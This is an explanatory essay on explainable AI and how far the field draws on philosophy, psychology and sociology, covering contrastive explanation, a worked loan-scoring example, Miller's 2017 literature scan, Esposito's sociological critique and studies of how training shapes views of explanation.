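# Explainable AI and the social sciences: how much the field has drawn on them, and whether its disciplinary makeup explains the gap

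## What explainable AI is, and what the social sciences say about explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to read scans. Many of these systems are "black boxes", models with so many internal numbers that even their builders cannot read off why a given input led to a given output. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, define the field as developing and applying algorithms that explain the outputs of AI systems. Miller (2018), a computer scientist, faults the field in his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* for trusting its own intuitions about good explanations. In his definition, an explainer reveals the causes of a decision to a person, which makes XAI a problem of interaction between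 people and machines. On that view, an algorithm can be correct and still fail to explain if the person learns nothing from it.

The need for explainable AI predates the name. In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI programs were expert systems, which reasoned from rules that human specialists supplied. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component. A doctor could ask why it was requesting a test result, and it would print the rule it was working through. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the explainers of that generation as attempts to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. This was feasible because the rules were already close to words. A neural network has no such rules to print, although researchers were trying to explain neural networks by the 1990s. Interest in explanation declined after the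 expert systems and revived around 2016, when the US military research agency DARPA invited proposals for the programme that most accounts credit with the name XAI.

### The main kinds of method

Most current methods are post hoc, meaning that a second algorithm produces the explanation after the model is trained. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. A popular version, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory. In principle, it adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far each one moves the output. Another, LIME, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near a single case and uses the formula's coefficients as the contributions. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision, such as an income $200 higher.

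Some researchers do without the second algorithm and build a model that a person can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a points formula. Others try to work out what particular components of a neural network compute, an approach often called mechanistic interpretability.

When the explainer is separate from the model, its explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its output. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that the recipient finds it convincing. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model never used it. An applicant might well accept that explanation even though it is false.

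### How people explain things to each other

In this debate, "social sciences" usually means philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller uses the term this way and does not include sociology. He and others want XAI to draw on findings about everyday explanation, which concerns why a particular thing happened rather than what laws govern things of its kind.

A farmer in India may put a famine down to drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to stock food reserves. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton uses this case to argue that the two are answering different questions. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why it struck India rather than some other country. Lipton started from the view, set out in *Contrastive Explanation*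 (1990), that explaining an event means giving its cause, and he added a rule about which cause to give. He called the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Under his rule, the Difference Condition, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

A medical example of his shows why the wording matters. Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis but no longer explains the contrast. The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a slightly different test, which requires a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Smith's syphilis passes that test even when both men are infected, because his infection could never have given Jones paresis.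 Lewis's test therefore accepts Smith's syphilis as an explanation in a case where it does not explain the contrast.

Psychologists reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", and that the same words can carry several. For example, someone who asks why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan may mean "rather than fight on by conventional means", and the answer is that it wanted to avoid the human cost of taking one Pacific island after another. They may instead mean "rather than on North Korea in 1951", and the answer is that in 1945 nobody could retaliate in kind. This implied alternative, or foil, also helps whoever has to answer. In a separate paper on contrastive questions, Miller (2018) points out that it shows what the questioner had expected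 to happen, and so what they do not know.

Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, disagree that every why-question has a foil. They think people ask some why-questions simply because they are curious about the causal story. The experimental evidence supports a claim a bit weaker than the universal one. Chin-Parker and Cantelon had some participants describe robots and others explain why the robots belonged to a category. The describers listed more features overall, and the explainers picked out the features that set the categories apart.

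A foil rules out some causes but often leaves too many. Hilton uses an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, in which a train would not have crashed had it been slower, or lighter, or had the rail not been bent. All three conditions were necessary, but people name the bent rail as the cause because trains normally run at that speed with that load. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same tendency to pick out what was abnormal when they asked participants to complete an "if only" sentence about a Mr Jones, killed in a car accident on his way home. Participants tended to imagine a different route when he had taken an unusual one, and more often imagined a different departure time when he had left work early and taken his usual route.

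When people imagine how an outcome could have been avoided, they also tend to change events that someone controlled. Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr Bianchi who gets home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she dies. Four events had delayed him, including heavy traffic and his decision to stop at a bar. When asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not stopping there was normal for him.

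How people arrive at these choices is less settled than the choices themselves. Cheng and Novick (1991) proposed a rival account, in which people compare the probability of the effect when a candidate cause is present with its probability when the cause is absent:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause}) - P(\text{effect} \mid \text{no cause})$$

On this account, oxygen does not explain a house fire because it does not vary among the cases people have in mind, so no separate notion of abnormality is needed. This account descends from Harold Kelley's 1967 covariation model, which holds that people find causes by checking what varies with the effect. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, advise XAI researchers to discount Kelley's model as no longer valid. Yet Hilton, one of the psychologists they rely on most, wrote in 1991 that people's inferences came very close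 to the model when experimenters supplied all the information it calls for. Engineers who look to this literature for a specification will therefore find unresolved disagreements.

People explain intentional behaviour differently from fires and crashes, by citing the person's beliefs and desires. In an example from Knobe and Malle, a man ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room, which explains his running even if there was no bear. Malle (2004) developed this account into a general theory in *How the Mind Explains Behavior*, which treats explaining behaviour as both a cognitive and a social act. The theory separates a person's reasons from the background to those reasons, such as personality or culture, and from whatever enabled the action to succeed. People explain unintended behaviour by citing causes rather than reasons.

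In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Miller infers that people will expect an AI system's behaviour to be explained in the same terms. This is easier to accept for programs that contain explicit goals, such as the planner of a search-and-rescue robot, than for classifiers. The study also shows only how people describe moving shapes, not whether users understand software better when its behaviour is explained in terms of beliefs and desires.

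People also prefer simple explanations. In a study by Read and Marcus-Newhall, participants considered why a woman named Cheryl had gained weight, felt tired and was nauseous. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus. But three separate causes occurring together are also improbable, so participants may only have been judging probability. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) ran four experiments to separate the effects of simplicity and probability, counting an explanation as simpler when it cites fewer causes. Some participants had to choose between one disease and a combination of diseases, with base rates that made the combination likelier. Many still chose the single disease, and the combination had to be much likelier before they switched.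 The preference weakened when Lombrozo stated the joint probability explicitly.

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* concludes that people fall back on simplicity when they lack unambiguous information about probability, which is a narrower claim than that they prefer simple explanations to likely ones. A later experiment with 544 adults, *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, found that the preference also depends on how causes and effects are related. It was strong when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects, modest when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and reversed under a third arrangement. The finding therefore doesn't justify building a system that always offers a single cause.

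Miller remarks that if the aim is to win a user's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better. That advice favors plausibility over faithfulness, and a lender or a hospital could abuse it.

Finally, explaining something to someone is a form of conversation. Hilton proposed that good explanations follow the four rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice listed in 1975: say what you have grounds to believe, say as much as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and then explained the assault to a listener. Some believed the listener already knew about George himself, while others believed the listener knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants cited whatever they thought the listener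 didn't know, so their explanations of the same event varied with the audience.

Too much information can also weaken an explanation. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student, David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been drawn at random, which suggests that they had otherwise assumed the facts were mentioned for a reason. Martens and colleagues mention a SHAP explanation that lists the top 100 features for a rejected loan applicant. If Tetlock and Boettger's result carries over to such lists, the ninety or so minor features would weaken the effect of the few that matter.

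Principles of conversation may also explain some of the other findings. In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard build a formal theory of causal explanation on these principles. They use it to derive the familiar virtues of good explanations and some of the ways norms affect causal judgement.

### A refused loan

A small example shows what these findings would change. A lender scores applicants with a formula:

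$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} + 1 \times \text{years in job}$$

Income and debt are measured in tens of thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 5 or more. One applicant scores 4 and wants to know why they were rejected.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average applicant | 5 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
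| Approved friend | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Feature attribution compares the applicant with a baseline, commonly the average. For a linear formula like this one, each input's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. Income contributes 2 × (4 − 5) = −2, debt −3 × (2 − 1) = −3, and years in the job 1 × (2 − 4) = −2. These add up to −7, the difference between the applicant's score of 4 and the baseline score of 11. SHAP with this baseline would return the same numbers. The contributions are perfectly faithful to the formula, but they give the applicant three reasons for the low score and no obvious way to choose among them.

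Suppose the applicant asked because the friend, who has the same income and time in the job, got the loan. The question is then "why me rather than her?", and the answer is debt alone. Income and time in the job still matter just as much in the calculation, but they are the same for both people.

Attribution can also be contrastive. Running the attribution again with the friend as the baseline gives 0, −3 and 0, which is the contrastive answer. Attribution against the average is contrastive too. Its foil is a typical applicant, and Miller suggests the normal case as a default when the questioner names no other. But the software's designer chose that foil, and the applicant may have had another in mind.

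A counterfactual explanation takes "approved" as the foil and identifies changes that would lead to it. The applicant would be approved with 5,000 more income, about 3,300 less debt, or one more year in the job. All three are true, so someone still has to choose among them. The findings on selection give some reason to choose debt, because it is double the average and the applicant can change it more easily than time in the job. If the applicant already knows that debt was the problem, repeating it breaks Grice's maxim of quantity, and it is more useful to say how much to pay off.

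The example is simple because the friend differs from the applicant in only one cause. Lipton concedes that this is rare in real cases, and that his account needs to say more about cases with several differences. If the friend's income were 5 instead of 4, she would differ from the applicant in two ways, worth 2 points and 3 points, and matching her on either one would have got the applicant approved. The Difference Condition gives no basis for choosing between income and debt here, so the choice depends on looser considerations of abnormality, control and what the listener knows.

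None of these answers shows that debt makes people bad borrowers. Martens and colleagues separate the question of why the system denied someone credit from that of why the person is not creditworthy. The formula explains only the denial, but an applicant who is told "because of your debt" may easily take it as an answer to both questions.

### What drawing on the social sciences could mean

Whether XAI draws adequately on this work depends on what counts as drawing on it, which can mean at least four things. A research group writing a paper on explaining loan refusals might cite Hilton in the introduction and then present an ordinary list of attributions. It might base its design on the research, which can be called "borrowing", for instance by writing an algorithm that asks applicants for a foil and returns only the differences. It might run a user study, which tests explanations on people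 by experiment, interview or questionnaire. Or it might collaborate with a psychologist.

A group can do any one of these without the others. Miller and colleagues separated some of them when they scored XAI papers in 2017. A paper earned one point for citing relevant social-science research based on human data, and two if its algorithm derived from such research. They marked separately whether its evaluation used data from human behavioural studies. They did not score collaboration, but recommended it at the end of their paper. A paper by Ribeiro and colleagues on explaining classifiers got zero for its use of social science, although Ribeiro and colleagues had run a series of experiments on people and worked out from them, for their own purposes, how people judge explanations.

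## The case that researchers build explanations for themselves

The charge that XAI researchers design for themselves began as a complaint about ordinary software. Alan Cooper, a programmer turned interaction designer, thought that software was often hard to use because the people who wrote the code also decided how it should behave. In a conference keynote, *The Inmates are Running the Asylum*, Cooper (1999) compared this to building contractors telling the architects where to put the windows. In his book of the same title (2004), he gives programmers the mock species name *Homo logicus* and writes that they give up simplicity for control and success for understanding, and focus on what is possible at the expense of what is probable. Such a person might well want to see all hundred features behind a loan refusal, when the applicant only wants to know what to change. Cooper based this portrait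 on his own observations, though, and meant it partly as a joke.

Miller and colleagues apply the argument to their own field, including themselves. Most AI researchers, they write, are "building explanatory agents for ourselves, rather than for the intended users". They attribute this more to expertise than to taste. The people who understand a complex model best decide what counts as a good explanation of it, and Miller adds in his later survey that they are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. This is plausible, since a researcher who has worked with Shapley values for years may no longer notice that a bar chart of them needs explaining. But Miller and his co-authors did not test it, for instance by asking researchers to predict which explanations would help users and then checking with the users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate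 Explainability with Humans*, cite a related finding by Siu and colleagues that domain experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand XAI methods they helped to design. That finding concerns experts' judgement of their own understanding, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

Cooper wanted interaction designers to take the decisions away from programmers. Miller and colleagues would leave AI researchers in charge, provided that the researchers build on existing models of how people explain, test the results on people and work with social scientists. Their criticism is therefore about what researchers read and test, which anyone can check by looking at the researchers' papers.

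In his survey, Miller extended the warning to the field as a whole, writing that most XAI work "uses only the researchers' intuition of what constitutes a 'good' explanation". The call for *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, a 2018 workshop at OZCHI, an Australian conference on human-computer interaction, repeated the phrase almost word for word. In the abstract for his invited talk there, Miller described most XAI work as "ignorant of the social sciences". The organisers were all at his university and two of them had a paper with him on the programme, so their call is hardly independent support for his view. Miller's survey cites as evidence a scan of the literature that he, Howe and Sonenberg carried out in 2017.

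### The 2017 scan

The scan covered the reading list of an XAI workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The organisers had asked people to send in related papers, and their website listed 23 by 16 May 2017. Miller and colleagues, who were submitting their own paper to the workshop, liked the list because the XAI community had compiled it and they had not contributed to it. They excluded Lombrozo's 2012 survey of psychological research on explanation because it was not about AI. They judged five of the other 22 papers to be off topic, which left 17.

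Miller and colleagues print separate totals for borrowing and for behavioural evaluation, but their appendix gives the scores paper by paper, which makes it possible to set the two against each other:

| Borrowing score | On-topic papers | Behavioural evaluation | No behavioural evaluation | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cites no qualifying research) | 11 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 (cites some) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
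| 2 (builds on it) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

The unclear case cited a cognitive-science article that Miller and colleagues could not find. The three papers in the last column were reviews or position papers, with no method to evaluate.

Miller and colleagues describe the field more harshly than their numbers support. They write that only four papers cited relevant research and that one of those built on it, but their table has four papers scoring 1 and a fifth scoring 2. They also write that serious human behavioural experiments "are not currently being undertaken", although four of the 14 papers that could have included a behavioural evaluation did. They may not have considered those four serious, but they don't explain why, and they describe one of them as remarkable work.

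Miller and colleagues may have scored one paper too generously. The only paper with a score of 2 is a 2005 article by Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt on explanation in case-based reasoning, a technique in which a program solves a new problem by recalling similar old ones. A 2 requires an algorithm derived from social-science research, but in the appendix Miller and colleagues describe the article as a survey paper and exempt it from evaluation for that reason. If the 2 is a mistake, no on-topic paper on the list had built its method on social science, and the charge is stronger than they made it.

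The borrowing rule restricts which sources count, but not how a paper uses them. To count, a cited work had to treat human explanation as a main topic and support its claims with data from experiments on people, which excludes most philosophy. A paper that built an algorithm on Lipton's Difference Condition would have scored 0 if it cited only Lipton, and so would a paper that cited only Grice, even though Miller and colleagues recommend both to the field. But a paper with a single qualifying reference earned a point even if nothing else in it depended on that reference. Suh and colleagues considered reusing the rule and found it hard to tell which computer-science papers would count as sources.

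A score of 0 also didn't mean that researchers had ignored their users. Miller and colleagues concede that Ribeiro and colleagues' paper introducing LIME, which scored 0, rested on experiments with people. But they argue that many researchers cannot run such experiments, and that existing research is a sound place for them to start. In the conclusion of his survey, Miller cites LIME and work by Kulesza and colleagues on debugging models through explanations among projects of the kind he wants that already have impressive results. The paper by Kulesza and colleagues on the reading list had also scored 0.

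All four papers with behavioural evaluations scored 0 for borrowing. This may be chance. Of the thirteen papers with clear scores on both measures, three borrowed and four had behavioural evaluations. If both groups were chosen at random from the thirteen, they would have no paper in common about 29% of the time. Still, the scan gives no evidence that researchers who neglect psychology also neglect users.

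The list is too short to give a precise estimate for the field. Five of the 16 papers with a clear score (31%) cited qualifying research. Even if the list had been a random sample of XAI papers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 56%. The papers also aren't independent of each other. The five represent only three groups, because two come from one group of researchers on automated planning and two more share the authors Cassens and Aamodt.

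The list is also an odd basis for a claim about current research, since its papers date from 1991 to 2017. But including the older papers makes the field look better. Of the 12 papers from 2014 onwards with a clear score, three cited qualifying research and none scored 2.

Miller and colleagues present this work as a light, "merely illustrative" scan, and add that its results match many other papers they have read. So the general claim rests mostly on the judgement of three researchers, at least one of whom knew the XAI literature well. Their judgement is some evidence for the claim, but it is not a measurement of the field.

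Later authors have sometimes treated it as one and got it wrong. Suh and colleagues describe the 23 entries as papers published at the workshop and report that none included empirical testing. The entries were a reading list, and five of the 22 scored papers, four of them on topic, had behavioural evaluations. Suh and colleagues were probably misled by the sentence about serious experiments not being undertaken. Their error distorts comparisons over time, because any later share of tested papers looks like progress from zero in 2017 but could be a decline from the actual figure of 29%, or four of the 14 on-topic papers.

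### What Miller wants researchers to build

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation and picked out four findings that he believed most AI researchers did not know. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, they select a few causes out of many, they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and they fit an explanation to the listener. To show what a system built on these findings might do, he wrote an imaginary conversation between a user and a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. The program has labelled one picture a spider, and the user asks why it is not a beetle. The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks how it knows there are eight, it highlights the legs it counted. The user then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods.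 To hold a conversation like this, a system has to let the user choose the alternative it compares against, remember what it has already told them, and guess what they have inferred.

It also needs a way to respond when the user does not accept an answer. Miller suggests starting from the philosopher Douglas Walton's formal rules for explanatory dialogues. Under these rules, the explainer can test the listener's understanding with new questions, because people sometimes wrongly believe they have understood. Another rule allows the dialogue to end for practical reasons, so that a user cannot prolong it forever by asking "why?"

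Miller's example of borrowing a cognitive bias is less reassuring. Bekele and colleagues built a system that classifies whether two images show the same person. To explain its decisions, they drew on the inherence bias, people's tendency to explain things by inherent features. The explanation cites inherent features such as age or hair colour when the system judges that the images show different people, and clothing or a backpack when it judges that they show the same person. Miller calls this an excellent example, but notes that Bekele and colleagues had not yet evaluated it. They aimed to make the explanations more acceptable, that is, more plausible. If the system had told two people apart by a backpack, its explanation would leave the backpack out.

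Some of what Miller asks for already existed decades ago. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, a program from the first wave of research on explanation, explained complex principles in dialogue with a user. It kept a record of the user's knowledge and level of expertise, which it updated when the user answered questions, such as whether they knew a certain term, or asked for clarification. Moore and Paris built a system that also represented the effect of each statement on the listener, so that it could recover from a misunderstanding. Weiner's BLAH adjusted its explanations to the user's knowledge, which Weiner justified by citing one of Grice's maxims. These systems had weaknesses, and Cawsey tested hers only informally on a few people. EDGE and the system by Moore and Paris were also meant for uses such as tutoring, and did not explain an AI system's own decisions.

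Miller suspects that interaction dropped out of XAI because researchers began explaining a different kind of system. Rules and plans suit a dialogue about goals, whereas a neural network must first be simplified into something a person could discuss. This complicates the argument he took from Cooper. If AI researchers in the first wave did their own design work and still designed for their users, then leaving technical people in charge cannot be the whole reason their successors did not.

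Miller and colleagues accept that an XAI paper can do without a user study, particularly at an early stage, when a simpler proxy is a valid test. They also think it unrealistic to expect AI researchers to master several hundred articles on explanation as well as their own field. In his survey, Miller adds that the findings will not suit every application and that the models need more work before engineers can use them.

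### Esposito and the missing sociologists

Miller's list of disciplines does not include sociology. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), Elena Esposito, a sociologist at the universities of Bologna and Bielefeld, calls the sociological perspective "singularly absent" from the debate about XAI, apart from occasional references to Grice's maxims. She grants that philosophers have studied the logic of explanations and psychologists the thinking behind them, but she expects sociology to make the key contribution on how people use algorithms and how algorithms affect society.

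Esposito's own contribution is to argue against the assumption that nobody can explain a system without seeing into it. Researchers who accept the assumption must choose between accurate models that nobody can follow and simpler ones that may perform worse. Her argument draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication. Luhmann held that each person's thoughts remain their own, and that listeners construct an understanding out of what the speaker offers, with a shared language and shared social forms keeping the two sides coordinated. He denied that communication carries information from a sender to a receiver, as it does in the more familiar theory of Shannon and Weaver.

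On this theory, an explanation is a further communication that someone offers when the first was not enough. It succeeds, Esposito writes, "if the partner understands enough to respond, object, elaborate". People explain their decisions without revealing what went on in their brains, and she thinks it is a double standard to require more of a machine. In post-hoc explanation, the machine decides and a separate process then produces reasons to suit whoever is asking. Esposito therefore regards it as the normal way to explain anything, while others see it as a poor substitute for a transparent model.

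Which reasons are suitable depends on the social setting. Esposito takes four kinds of reasons from the sociologist Charles Tilly: conventions, stories, codes and technical accounts. A loan officer who cites a lending rule is giving a code, and a statistician who describes the scoring formula is giving a technical account. In her most interesting case, the law, Esposito (2021) argues in *Transparency versus explanation* that algorithms used in court could explain too much and too precisely. Lawyers can contest a decision because legal arguments leave room for more than one interpretation. An algorithm's argument is a series of formal steps. An opponent may find an error in them but has no interpretation to dispute, because the machine did not interpret anything. Under Grice's rules, speakers should avoid ambiguity, so a legal system designed around those rules could make this problem worse.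 Esposito, a sociologist, has noticed something about law as an institution that experiments on individual listeners would probably miss.

The theory is weaker on faithfulness. Esposito accepts that the information in an explanation will usually differ from what the machine used. In Martens and colleagues' example of the false "employment stability" reason, the applicant can respond and object, perhaps by producing ten years of payslips, so the explanation passes Esposito's test. But the payslips can't change the score. A loan officer who had named employment stability would be under some pressure to reconsider, because people are expected to stand by the reasons they give. An explanation written by a separate algorithm doesn't constrain the model in this way. Esposito does say that explanations should give users a form of control, which a false reason would not, but she doesn't say what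 should tie the reasons to the decision.

Federico Cabitza of the University of Milan-Bicocca raised a related worry in a published reply to Esposito's 2021 article. He argued that explanations persuade people, so a system that explains itself well may be better at misleading them when it is wrong. He would prefer users to stop treating such systems as partners in communication. Esposito agreed with his comments and answered that explanations should give users clues that help them control the results themselves. Her answer describes the goal but not how a user would recognise a misleading explanation. In her 2023 article she limits the claim, saying that a successful explanation means only that users can make sense of what the machine tells them and does not guarantee that they will use its results well.

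Esposito's description of sociology as absent was slightly too strong even when she made it. Borch and Min had published an article on the sociology of machine-learning explainability in 2022, based on automated trading. Esposito quotes their view that the subject is "too important to be left to the computer/data scientists" and engineers in *Explaining Machines* (2023), the introduction to a symposium. Keenan and Sokol also apply Luhmann's theory of communication to XAI in *Mind the Gap!* (2023). Computer scientists did not simply shut sociologists out, either. According to Esposito, anthropologists and psychologists took part in the conferences from which cybernetics grew in the 1940s and 1950s, and philosophers and linguists led the later debates about whether machines could think. The humanities and social sciences became less involved once the web and large datasets arrived, and most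 sociologists who stayed interested in algorithms turned to criticizing their effects, such as bias and filter bubbles.

Miller's programme would partly satisfy Esposito. They both treat explanation as an exchange that depends on who is asking, and both think it can use pictures as well as words. Walton's explainer, who checks whether the listener can answer new questions, applies a stricter version of her test. But Miller defines the social side of explanation as a transfer of knowledge, which is the idea Luhmann rejected. He also expects an explainer to reveal the causes of a decision, while Esposito thinks understandable reasons are enough. Miller's position on this is stronger when someone needs to act on the answer, as the applicant with the payslips shows.

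Esposito's complaint about social settings would remain. The listener in Miller's survey is mainly an individual with beliefs and gaps in knowledge. A refused loan applicant is also dealing with a bank, has a right under European law to contest automated decisions, and may need to know who can change the outcome. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes a method for addressing this, social transparency, in which an AI system's output comes with a record of who did what with it, when and why. The method works whether or not the model is a black box. A loan officer might see, for example, that two colleagues had overruled the model on similar applications the month before, and the reasons they gave. A designer who had read only Lipton and Hilton would have little reason to include such a record.

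## The case that the field's disciplinary makeup explains the gap

Most people who invent XAI methods studied computer science. Their training partly determines what they have read, which may be why they neglect research on explanation. This argument comes from the sociology of knowledge, which studies how social position, training and group membership shape what people accept as knowledge. Cooper criticised programmers for their tastes and habits, whereas the sociological argument concerns assumptions that members of a profession share so fully that they no longer see them as choices.

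*Ideology and Utopia* (1929), by Karl Mannheim, is the best-known early statement of the sociology of knowledge. Mannheim argued that people's place in society affects the questions and concepts that occur to them as well as the answers they give. In one of his examples, a peasant's son who spends his life in his village takes its way of thinking for granted. Another young man, who leaves for the city and gets used to life there, comes to see the village's way of thinking as one among several, because he has something to compare it with and not because he is cleverer.

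Mannheim exempted mathematics from his theory because a statement such as "two times two is four" doesn't show who first made it or where. Only part of XAI is exempt in this way. Anyone who accepts the axioms behind the Shapley value has to accept the formula, whatever their background. But no one can derive from axioms whether a list of Shapley values gives a refused loan applicant an explanation.

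In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann described how a choice comes to be taken for granted. Two people who work together develop routines and remember that they could have done things differently, but those who join later learn the routines simply as the way things are done. Training for an occupation passes on such routines, along with a vocabulary and a sense of what is relevant. In XAI, the researchers who first presented explanations as lists of feature contributions presumably knew they were choosing a format, but a student who arrived after SHAP became standard may never have thought of the format as a choice.

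Berger and Luckmann also held that what people learn for an occupation goes less deep than what they learn as children and is easier to set aside. Their theory gives much more reason to expect computer scientists to overlook their assumptions about explanation than to cling to them once someone has pointed them out.

Sociologists and anthropologists later studied scientists by watching them work. Their ideas resembled Berger and Luckmann's but had largely separate origins. In *A Reconciliation for Constructivism?*, Knorr Cetina credits Sismondo with recognising that science studies reinvented constructivism and that the result is in many ways a different doctrine.

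### Forsythe's fieldwork in AI laboratories

Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist, observed and interviewed people who built expert systems at several academic laboratories. These "knowledge engineers" were usually graduate students who sat down with a human expert and turned the expert's answers into rules. Forsythe's article *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) contrasts their idea of knowledge with the one that social scientists hold. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay about her work, summarises the contrasts, which come to seven:

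| | Knowledge engineers | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| What knowledge is | Easy to define | Very hard to define |
| Who has it | Experts have it and novices lack it | It depends on situation and culture |
| How people reason | By formal rules | In ways that social and cultural factors shape |
| Where it is | In the expert's mind | Also in the social and organisational order |
| Tacit knowledge | They tend to ignore it | They consider it crucial |
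| How to find it | Interview the expert | Also watch the expert at work |
| Where it applies | Everywhere | Locally |

The engineers' view affected what they built. They based most systems on a single expert, whom they treated as representative of a whole field. They also relied on interviews, in which experts can report only what they are aware of doing.

Forsythe noticed similar omissions when the engineers described their own jobs. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she reports that they used the word "work" selectively and connects this with the way they studied experts. Suppose a doctor often phones the laboratory to ask whether a test result is reliable. If neither the doctor nor the engineer thinks of the phone call as part of the work, no rule in the system will represent it. Expert systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", failing abruptly on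 problems just outside their subject. The engineers considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought the engineers' unstated assumptions contributed to it.

Miller makes much the same complaint about XAI researchers, but about explanation rather than knowledge. He too says that they trust their own sense of a concept that other disciplines find difficult, and overlook how it varies with the person and the situation. But Forsythe was describing knowledge engineers, not XAI researchers, although she did later study a program that explained migraine to patients.

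Roy accepts most of Forsythe's observations but disputes the cause. He argues that the engineers understandably came to think of knowledge as formal rules because they had to write it down that way. He points out that AI researchers outside expert systems had a broader view. Davis and colleagues, for example, wrote in 1993 that any representation of knowledge is a stand-in for the real thing and commits its builders to a view of what exists. A background in AI alone therefore can't explain the narrow view that Forsythe found.

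If Roy is right, XAI researchers may favour feature attribution because it is easy to compute for almost any model, and their views would change if their tools did. Forsythe's defenders could reply that students learn the tools and the assumptions together, and that someone had to choose the tools. This is true, but it makes the influence of the tools hard to separate from that of the assumptions, and Forsythe's fieldwork doesn't separate them. The example of Davis and colleagues supports Roy's view, though Roy wrote as a student and knew the laboratories only through Forsythe's account.

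### The argument in four steps

Applied to XAI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Most XAI researchers trained in computer science.
2. Training determines which questions look open to people and which look settled.
3. To people who trained in computer science, the question of what an explanation is looks settled.
4. Research on that question by philosophers and psychologists therefore looks irrelevant to them, and they don't read it.

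Critics who say that most XAI researchers are computer scientists usually haven't counted them. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) write in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that XAI methods often come from engineers and scientists with a mainly technical background, but they give no figures. Any count would depend on who is included in the field. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Who in Explainable AI* that researchers in human-computer interaction have long designed and studied systems that explain themselves. Including these researchers makes XAI look more mixed. The critics can reply that they mean the people who invent explanation methods, because those people decide what form an explanation takes.

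### How training affects the way people read explanations

There is better evidence that training matters. Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson, who described how data science students began to see the world as data once they had learned to work with algorithms and numbers. In another ethnographic study, business analysts judged a whole AI system good or bad by its accuracy score, while data scientists looking at the same score thought about the kinds of error behind it, such as false alarms and missed cases.

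In an experiment on explanations by Ehsan and colleagues, participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched three robots take the same actions while "thinking out loud" in different ways. One gave reasons in everyday English. Another only announced its moves, such as "I will move right". The third displayed unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how good each available action was, and it always took the action with the highest value.

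One group was 96 students on an AI course at a large public US university, who had already taken exams on the learning technique the robots used. The other was 53 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who reported knowing nothing about AI or programming. On a five-point knowledge test, the students averaged 4.73 and the workers 0.91. Everyone watched six videos of the robots succeeding and failing, ranked the robots on five qualities, and explained each ranking in writing.

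Taking both groups together, the robot that gave reasons came first. The groups disagreed about the other two:

| Quality | AI students preferred | Workers without AI background preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | No clear preference | Announced moves |
| Friendliness | Announced moves | Announced moves |
| Intelligence | Numbers | No clear preference |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | No clear preference | Announced moves |
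| Understandability | Announced moves | Announced moves |

Across all five qualities, the workers' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher were about twice the students'. The students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about 2.15 times the workers'. Because participants had to put the three robots in order, and the groups hardly differed over the robot that gave reasons, these two results largely reflect the same difference.

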